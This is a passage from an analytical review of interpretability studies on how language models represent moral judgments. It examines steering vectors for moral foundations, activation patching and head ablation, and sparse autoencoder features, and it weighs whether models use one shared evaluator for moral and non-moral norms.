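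The loyalty results are especially hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 labelled the features based on web text that strongly activated them, but could not confidently assign any of them to loyalty. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample of 50,000 documents. They may be right, but for now, the only clear connection between loyalty and the features that raise the loyalty score is that these features align with the loyalty vector.

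### Personal values and political ideology

One experiment by Yu and colleagues does compare effects in different directions. They computed a vector from authority to care and measured its effect on models' answers to a questionnaire about personal values, such as benevolence and conformity. They subtracted each model's average rating from its answers, so a general tendency to choose higher numbers would cancel out.

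Moral psychologists would expect steering towards care to raise universalism and benevolence and to lower tradition and conformity. The changes were in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, counting two broader scores that combine related values. This is some evidence that the vector does more than raise or lower all the ratings together.

The evidence is not strong, however. The two broader scores overlap with the individual ones, and predictions tended to succeed or fail together within a model. Four models matched every prediction, including one about political ideology, while the base version of Mistral 7B matched none. Ten of the 14 models matched most of the predictions. If each model had a 50% chance of doing so, at least that many would succeed about 9% of the time. The effects were also small. The largest was on conformity in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where the strongest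 steering changed the score by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

Yu and colleagues measured political ideology with a single question, answered from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Steering towards care made four models more liberal, as predicted, but made six more conservative and left four essentially unchanged. The four largest changes were all in the predicted direction, but the results are too inconsistent to support the paper's general claim that steering recovers the link between binding foundations and conservatism. Yu and colleagues suggest that training may stop instruction-tuned models from expressing political views. That cannot be the whole explanation, because four of the seven base models also moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

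### Removing a foundation's direction

Reblitz-Richardson compared how changing one foundation's direction in OLMo-2 7B affected that foundation and the others. Across 48 prompts, deleting the direction from the hidden states harmed the model's continuations about that foundation more, on average, than its continuations about the others. The difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding a direction also had a larger effect on its own foundation, with a difference that rose from 0.08 at the weakest setting to 3.59 at the strongest.

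These differences are better evidence of selectivity than on-target effects alone, because an effect common to all foundations would cancel out. But an average difference doesn't show the effect on each of the other foundations. For example, deleting the loyalty direction could damage authority almost as much as loyalty without affecting the other foundations, and the average could still look selective.

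Deleting a direction can also affect some foundations more than others even if the direction has nothing to do with morality, because deletion changes a hidden state most when the state lies far along that direction. If many care prompts took place in hospitals, deleting a direction for hospital vocabulary would change the hidden states for those prompts more than for prompts about treason. Reblitz-Richardson calls the experiments preliminary and notes that they had no random-direction control. A stricter control would delete non-moral directions along which the prompts differ just as much.

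### A published table of cross-effects

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, do publish all five scores. They gave Gemma 4 E4B, a small instruction-tuned model, a Norwegian version of the original questionnaire, on which each foundation scores between 6 and 36. They computed a loyalty vector from one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, and two further vectors from pairs of sentences about the individualizing and binding foundations. They added or subtracted five times the vector at layer 15. The first row of the table gives the scores without steering, and the other rows give the changes:

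| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Loyalty vector added | −7.7 | −7.8 | +5.7 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Loyalty vector subtracted | −4.8 | −5.0 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Individualizing vector added | −6.1 | −1.8 | +6.5 | +8.4 | +6.9 |
| Binding vector added | −17.6 | −11.8 | −2.1 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

Andersen and Dichas's steering vector raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points. It also raised the other two binding foundations, authority and sanctity, and lowered both individualizing ones, care and fairness. Moral Foundations Theory would predict this pattern, which suggests that the vector shifts the model toward the binding foundations as a group rather than toward loyalty alone.

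The remaining rows rule out both interpretations. The individualizing vector should have the opposite effect to the loyalty vector, but it also lowers care and fairness and raises the binding foundations. The cosine between these two vectors' rows of five changes is 0.92. Subtracting the loyalty vector should reverse the effects of adding it, so the cosine between those two rows should be −1, but it is 0.94.

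Most of these vectors flatten the answers, lowering high scores and raising low ones. When Andersen and Dichas added the loyalty vector, the gap between the highest and lowest foundation scores shrank from 12.6 points to 3.7. In two Qwen3 models, the same vector left all five scores within 0.13 points of one another. The questionnaire can detect selective changes, since Gemma's scores moved strongly in the expected directions when the prompt described a person with individualizing or binding values.

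Andersen and Dichas made each vector from a single pair of sentences, chose the steering strength using a different model, and tried only one layer. Results from such crude vectors do not show that Gemma lacks separate foundations, and the weaker steering that Yu and colleagues used may not flatten answers in this way. But the results do show that an on-target effect can appear even when a vector has no specific connection to its target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) states a similar problem for ethical frameworks in its title.

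An effect on the target foundation's score alone therefore cannot show that a direction is specific to that foundation, or even that it is moral. A better experiment would steer with all five foundation vectors at equal strength, measure all five scores each time, and include random and pleasantness vectors as controls. It should also ask the model how harmful each act is. The results would count against Schein and Gray's account only if the sanctity vector made the model rate a degrading act as more wrong but no more harmful.

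## Tracing the components that produce a moral verdict

Steering shows that a direction can influence a model's answers when researchers intervene on it. Researchers can also take a verdict the model reaches without intervention and trace it back to the components that produced it. If the model used different components to judge cruelty and betrayal, it would have something like a separate scale for each moral concern. "A single evaluator" would be the better description if the same components judged both, along with bad manners and poor workmanship.

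Finding the components that produce a moral verdict requires intervening on them, because a component can be active during a moral judgment without contributing to it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) catalogued one model's internal activity on 54 moral prompts, but left it to intervention studies to establish whether that activity affects the model's judgments. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini) intervened on 14 open models and compared moral verdicts with other kinds of verdicts.

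### Activation patching

A transformer updates its hidden states partly through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, has 512 of them. Activation patching tests what a head contributes by copying its output from one prompt into another.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with landmarks. The researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

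Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching would find the components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden, but not those that recognise that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both.

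Patching between good and bad versions of an act finds the heads that contribute to the verdict, but not those that only detect which moral concern is involved. For example, if one prompt describes comforting a crying child and the other describes mocking the child, both are about care. A head that only detects care would have the same output on both prompts, so copying its output from one to the other would change nothing. To learn whether different heads contribute to the verdict for different concerns, researchers have to compare the heads found for each kind of act.

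### Separating morality from other norms

A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A head that changes the answer could be responding to any of the three. To tell them apart, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by a particular standard:

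| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (the agent's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host of a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a mansion |
| Epistemic (evidence and reasoning) | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic |
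| Descriptive (nobody's conduct) | 40 | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

The two versions of each pair have the same length and differ in one to three tokens. Five annotators who did not know what the study was testing rated 242 candidate pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 in which at least four saw the intended difference. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

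Each phrase appeared in two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Every prompt began with the same two sentences, which described a sunny day at the beach as good and a flat tyre as bad, so that the model would continue with a word of praise or blame. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them completed plain text, so the results do not show how the instruction-tuned versions answer in a conversation.

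A phrase's score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus the total for 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". The difference between the two versions' scores measures how much more positive the model's predictions are for the better version.

### The share of the effect

Suppose that a model has only four heads. Comforting the child scores 0.7 and mocking the child scores −0.5, so the gap is 1.2. The researcher runs the model on the mocking version but copies in head A's output from the comforting version, and the score rises from −0.5 to −0.2. Head A's effect on this pair is 0.3. Repeating this for every head, and for a pair about prudence, might give these results:

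| Head | Effect on the moral pair | Share | Effect on the prudential pair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 60% | 0.12 | 60% |
| B | 0.10 | 20% | 0.02 | 10% |
| C | −0.05 | 10% | 0.02 | 10% |
| D | 0.05 | 10% | 0.04 | 20% |

A head's share is the absolute size of its effect divided by the sum of the absolute effects of all the heads:

share = |effect of the head| / sum of |effects of all heads|

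Heads A and B have a combined share of 80% on the moral pair and 70% on the prudential pair, a ratio of 1.14. Their combined raw effects are 0.40 and 0.14, so comparing raw effects alone would make them look almost three times as important for morality as for prudence. Most of that difference arises because patching any head changes this model's answer more on the moral pair.

The real models had the same problem. On an earlier set of pairs, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger raw effects for moral pairs than for descriptive ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model uses nearly all of its heads for morality.

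### The same heads for every norm

Liga and colleagues used that earlier set of 73 moral and 32 descriptive pairs to select the ten heads in each model whose raw effects on moral pairs most exceeded their effects on descriptive ones. They then measured these heads' shares on the new pairs, which they had not used for selection.

When the prompt contained the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares, averaged over the 14 models, was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads had a slightly smaller share for moral pairs. Before running the models on these pairs, the researchers had decided to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference, and both ratios fall in that range. Even without the word, the heads' share was four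 to five times that of ten random heads, so they were not simply detecting "morally".

If anything, the selection should have favoured moral pairs, which makes the result more convincing. The search could still have missed heads specific to morality, so the researchers also selected ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured morality by a ratio of only 1.04, while heads selected the same way for other norms favoured those norms by 1.01.

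The ratio depended somewhat on the prompt. Without the two opening sentences, it rose to 1.12 for prompts ending in "is morally" and to 1.08 when "socially" replaced "morally". This suggests that much of the small preference for moral pairs comes from having a cue word with no examples before it.

These heads had a share about a fifth larger for the non-moral norms than for descriptive pairs. This could mean that they specialise in judging conduct, but the descriptive pairs were also all about things, such as harvests. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share for these pairs as for the non-moral norms. With the word, their share was about halfway between those for the pairs about things and the non-moral norms.

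So the heads contribute to judgments of good and bad luck as well as good and bad behaviour. Pleasantness would explain this, but the heads probably carry more than that, because they had about the same share for epistemic pairs as for moral ones, and verifying a statistic is no more pleasant than trusting it. Cho and colleagues found that models mix moral good with other kinds of good when rating grammar and price, and these heads could also be one place where that mixing happens.

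These heads also respond to a badly trimmed hedge, which need not have a victim, so they cannot be detecting only harm. Perceived harm could still determine their input when the model judges a moral act. Schein and Gray's harm account is about why people find something immoral, and it doesn't require a separate mechanism for every other kind of disapproval.

### What happens without these heads

Patching tests whether a component is enough to restore an answer, while removal tests whether the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two simple circuits. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, copying in one of them restores the answer, but removing one has no effect. If the model needs both, removing either one spoils the answer, but copying in just one does not restore it. A head that matters in patching may therefore be dispensable, so the researchers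 also tested removal.

The researchers replaced the output of each of the ten heads with its average over all prompts, which deletes information about the particular phrase. The table shows the percentage of the gap that this removed, as a median across the models. For every row except the last, they calculated the gap from the log ratio of positive to negative words, because some of these prompts rarely lead to either. For the last row, they compared how strongly the model favoured the labels "A" and "B".

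| Prompt | Moral | Other norms | Descriptive | Ten random heads, moral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences, then "… is morally" | 28% | 34% | 28% | 2% |
| Opening sentences, then "… is" | 26% | 30% | 23% | 2% |
| "… is socially" | 37% | 35% | 22% | 4% |
| "… is" | 24% | 22% | 14% | 3% |
| A question asking whether it is good or bad | 30% | 35% | 30% | 3% |
| A choice between the two versions | 24% | 21% | 13% | 5% |

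In every row, removing the heads harmed moral judgments and judgments about other norms about equally. This is stronger evidence for a common evaluator than patching alone, because removing heads that the models needed only for morality would have left judgments about other norms intact.

The researchers also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in average score between the two groups by 37–39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1–3%. The result therefore extends to sentences that the researchers did not write. Because all the scenarios concern morality, this test cannot show whether the heads are specific to it.

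The models still judged most of the scenarios correctly. With "morally" in the prompt, the chance that an acceptable scenario scored higher than an unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. Much of the computation must happen elsewhere, or other heads may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones, and cite one study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Shi likewise found that deleting the directions for acceptability and for the kind of question had almost no selective effect on a model's answers, and attributes this to redundancy.

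The last row of the table shows the weakest result. In that test, the model chose between "Option A" and "Option B", so neither the prompt nor the answer contained a word of praise or blame. The ten heads mattered more than any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for other norms. In the other models, the test doesn't clearly show that the heads matter for a choice. The heads may partly belong to a mechanism for producing words like "good" and "wrong" rather than for evaluating in general.

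### One direction from bad to good

When the prompt ends in "morally", the heads directly contribute a median of only 2.2% of the difference between positive and negative words in the answer. They act mostly through later parts of the model, which also respond similarly to moral and non-moral norms. In the late layers of every model, the neurons' average changes from the better version to the worse one correlated at 0.70 to 0.94 between moral pairs and pairs about other norms.

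Liga and colleagues then computed a good–bad direction by subtracting the mean hidden state of the worse versions from that of the better versions, at the last token of the prompt. They computed it from half of the moral and non-moral norm pairs, then added it to the model's hidden states for the other half and for the descriptive pairs. Adding the direction once, three quarters of the way through the layers, raised the scores of both versions by 40–240% of the usual gap between them for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs in all 14 models.

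The direction computed from moral pairs alone had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the direction computed from pairs about other norms alone (angles of 44° to 20°). With a single good–bad axis, this cosine should be near 1. The measured values make separate, unrelated scales for morality and other norms very unlikely, at least at this point in the model.

However, this point is just before the model produces a word of praise or blame, and the same 28 words count as answers for every pair, so some of the similarity could come from the upcoming word rather than from a common idea of goodness. In several models, reversing a direction built only from the answer words removed most or all of the preference for the better version. In Llama-3.2-1B, the preference fell by 112% for moral pairs and 104% for other norms, which means it reversed slightly. A stronger test would compare the directions in earlier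 layers, at the words that distinguish kindness from cruelty or good manners from bad.

### The models also know which standard applies

A model can use a common evaluator for a theft and a rude remark and still treat them as different sorts of things. The researchers gave each model five example sentences and then asked it to complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". They compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". The most probable standard matched the annotators' judgment 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the example sentences, it matched 54–76% of the time.

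The information is also present when the prompt contains no request for it. For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which takes an intermediate hidden state and estimates what the model is about to output by replacing the remaining layers with a linear approximation. On prompts ending in just "is", the lens at the best layer gave moral words a higher probability for a random moral phrase than for a random phrase about another norm 95–99% of the time.

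The ten heads that carry the verdict also carry information about the standard. A classifier given only what these heads wrote into the hidden state identified the standard with a median accuracy of 83%. But a classifier using ten random heads did equally well, so this information is not concentrated in the heads that carry the verdict.

Wording and topic could explain some of this, since phrases about morality mention children and theft more often than phrases about etiquette do. The researchers therefore wrote "twins", pairs of phrases that differ mainly in who bears the consequences. In one pair, one phrase is about driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt, and the other is about leaving one's own unfastened. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the moral twin the higher moral score about 90% of the time, although language models, not people, had checked these phrases.

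The twins also test an idea close to Schein and Gray's dyad of an agent and a victim. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the model preferred the better version more strongly when someone else was at risk than when only the agent was. The preference was never significantly weaker. So some models give extra weight to harm to others, even though the ten heads had about the same share for both twins in nearly every model where the researchers measured it.

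### How far the standard affects the verdict

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers removed the direction that the lens associates with moral words as opposed to words for other standards, or replaced it with the direction for safety words. In seven of the eight models, all but Llama-3.2-1B, either change reduced the preference for the morally better version by 2–11%. The effect on other norms was about half as large or absent, and the preference in descriptive pairs fell by at most 2%. When the prompt contained "morally", the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

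This is good evidence that information about which standard is at stake contributes slightly to the verdict. The direction came from words such as "morality" and "safety", not from the test phrases, so the researchers could not have tailored it to those phrases by accident. A model whose only moral information was a single number for good and bad would not show this pattern. If the model produced each kind of verdict separately, removing its moral direction should have done far more damage.

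The researchers also built a second direction for the standard, the difference of means between moral phrases and phrases about other norms. Adding it made every model more likely to call something a matter of morality. Its cosine with the good–bad direction ranged across models from −0.01, which is almost perpendicular, to −0.47, where the direction towards "this is a moral matter" also points partly towards "this is bad".

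This doesn't necessarily mean that the models consider morality itself bad. Suppose that a hidden state has one number for goodness and another for being a moral matter:

| Phrase | Better version | Worse version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | (2, 3) | (−4, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Etiquette | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

In this toy model, cruelty is much worse than bad manners, while kindness is only a little better than good manners, so the average moral phrase is slightly negative. The direction from the average etiquette phrase to the average moral phrase is (−1, 3), which has a cosine of −0.32 with the good–bad direction (1, 0). This direction mixes the two coordinates even though they are independent.

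The real direction behaved as if it contained such a mixture. In prompts without "morally", adding it lowered the scores of every kind of phrase, by 5–51% of the usual gap, and did not consistently affect moral phrases more than others. Research on foundation directions could have the same problem. If a dataset's sanctity texts describe more severe violations than its loyalty texts, steering from loyalty to sanctity could make all of a model's verdicts harsher.

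### Features that respond to the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also looked for moral features in 14 sparse autoencoders, which they had for seven of the models. They compared moral phrases with neutral ones and found between 37 and 222 apparently moral features in each autoencoder. But most of the neutral prompts ended in "is typically", while the moral ones ended in "is morally". In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers swapped the endings and measured how active these features were:

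| Content | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| Other norms | morally | 0.108 |
| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |
| Moral | typically | 0.007 |
| Neutral | typically, or a similar word | 0.001 |

The features responded much more to the word "morally" than to moral content. On the new pairs, a phrase about a harvest ending in "is morally" activated them at least 70% as much as a moral phrase did, in all 14 autoencoders. The word's position also mattered. In the ten autoencoders from deeper layers, opening a sentence about a moral matter with "Morally speaking" produced a median of 18% of the activation that ending it with "morally" did. With no cue, the figure was 16%.

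The problem also affects features that seem to detect reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the model and the data.

These models may still have moral features. The autoencoders reproduced whole hidden states fairly well but captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a phrase. When the researchers compared moral phrases with other norms, using the same ending for both, they found smaller sets of features that mostly followed moral content in 11 of the 14 autoencoders. In a separate search, they selected features using half of the new pairs and tested the effect of removing them on the other half. When the prompt did not include "morally", removing the features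 weakened moral verdicts by 5–10% in four of the ten autoencoders tested, with little effect on other norms.

The same check would be worth applying to individual foundations. Yu and colleagues report sparse features with clear links to particular foundations, but text about each foundation has its own vocabulary. A feature for care might respond to "suffering" wherever it appears, even in a sentence about a company suffering a fall in sales. Researchers could test whether the feature responds to the moral concern or the vocabulary by adding such words to neutral sentences and by describing cruelty without them.

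### Harm, fairness and loyalty in one group

The study mainly compares morality with other norms, so it does not directly show whether morality has one axis or several. Its moral pairs involve harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, but not authority or sanctity. The researchers pool these pairs in almost every analysis.

Pooling pairs about harm with pairs about loyalty could hide differences between them. Suppose the ten heads had a share of 40% for harm and 20% for loyalty, and the two kinds of pairs were equally common. The average would be 30%. If the heads also had a share of 30% for other norms, the ratio would be 1, even though the heads were twice as important for harm as for loyalty.

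There is some reason to doubt that this happened. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was between 0.95 and 1.09 when the researchers compared moral pairs with each of the other four norms separately. If the same heads have similar shares for cruelty, poor manners, ugly workmanship and careless reasoning, it would be surprising if their shares for betrayal were very different. The result therefore makes a common evaluator for the moral foundations more likely, although the researchers didn't test for one.

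An appendix contains the only breakdown by moral concern. The researchers counted the neurons that responded differently to two groups of 32 pairs, once with "morally" in the prompt and once without, for a total of 28 counts per comparison:

| Groups | Neurons that responded differently |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the moral pairs | At most 2 in 25 of the 28 counts; 900–1,100 in the other three |
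| Care and the remaining moral pairs | 13–1,900 |
| Moral pairs and other norms | 180–47,000 |

Care differs from the other moral concerns, but much less than morality differs from other norms. The second difference was larger in every model, by a median factor of 38 when the prompt contained "morally" and 18 when it didn't. This would fit the view that the moral concerns are variations within one domain. The difference between care and the other concerns could also reflect topic, since phrases about care may mention children and injuries more often. Liga and colleagues found that differences between kinds of non-moral norm did not consistently exceed the difference between care and the other moral pairs, so they consider the counts too ambiguous to separate a difference of standard from a difference of topic. They also did not test whether the neurons that distinguish care affect verdicts.

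Patching could answer the question more directly if the two prompts differed in the moral concern rather than in how good the conduct was. A researcher could pair an act of cruelty with an act of betrayal that people consider equally wrong, copy each head's output from one prompt to the other, and ask the model how wrong the act is and whether it concerns harm or loyalty. Heads that changed the second answer but not the first would represent the concern separately from the verdict. To test whether each concern also has its own evaluator, the researcher could patch between good and bad versions of acts within each of the five foundations, including authority and sanctity, and compare how much each head contributes to the verdict in each.
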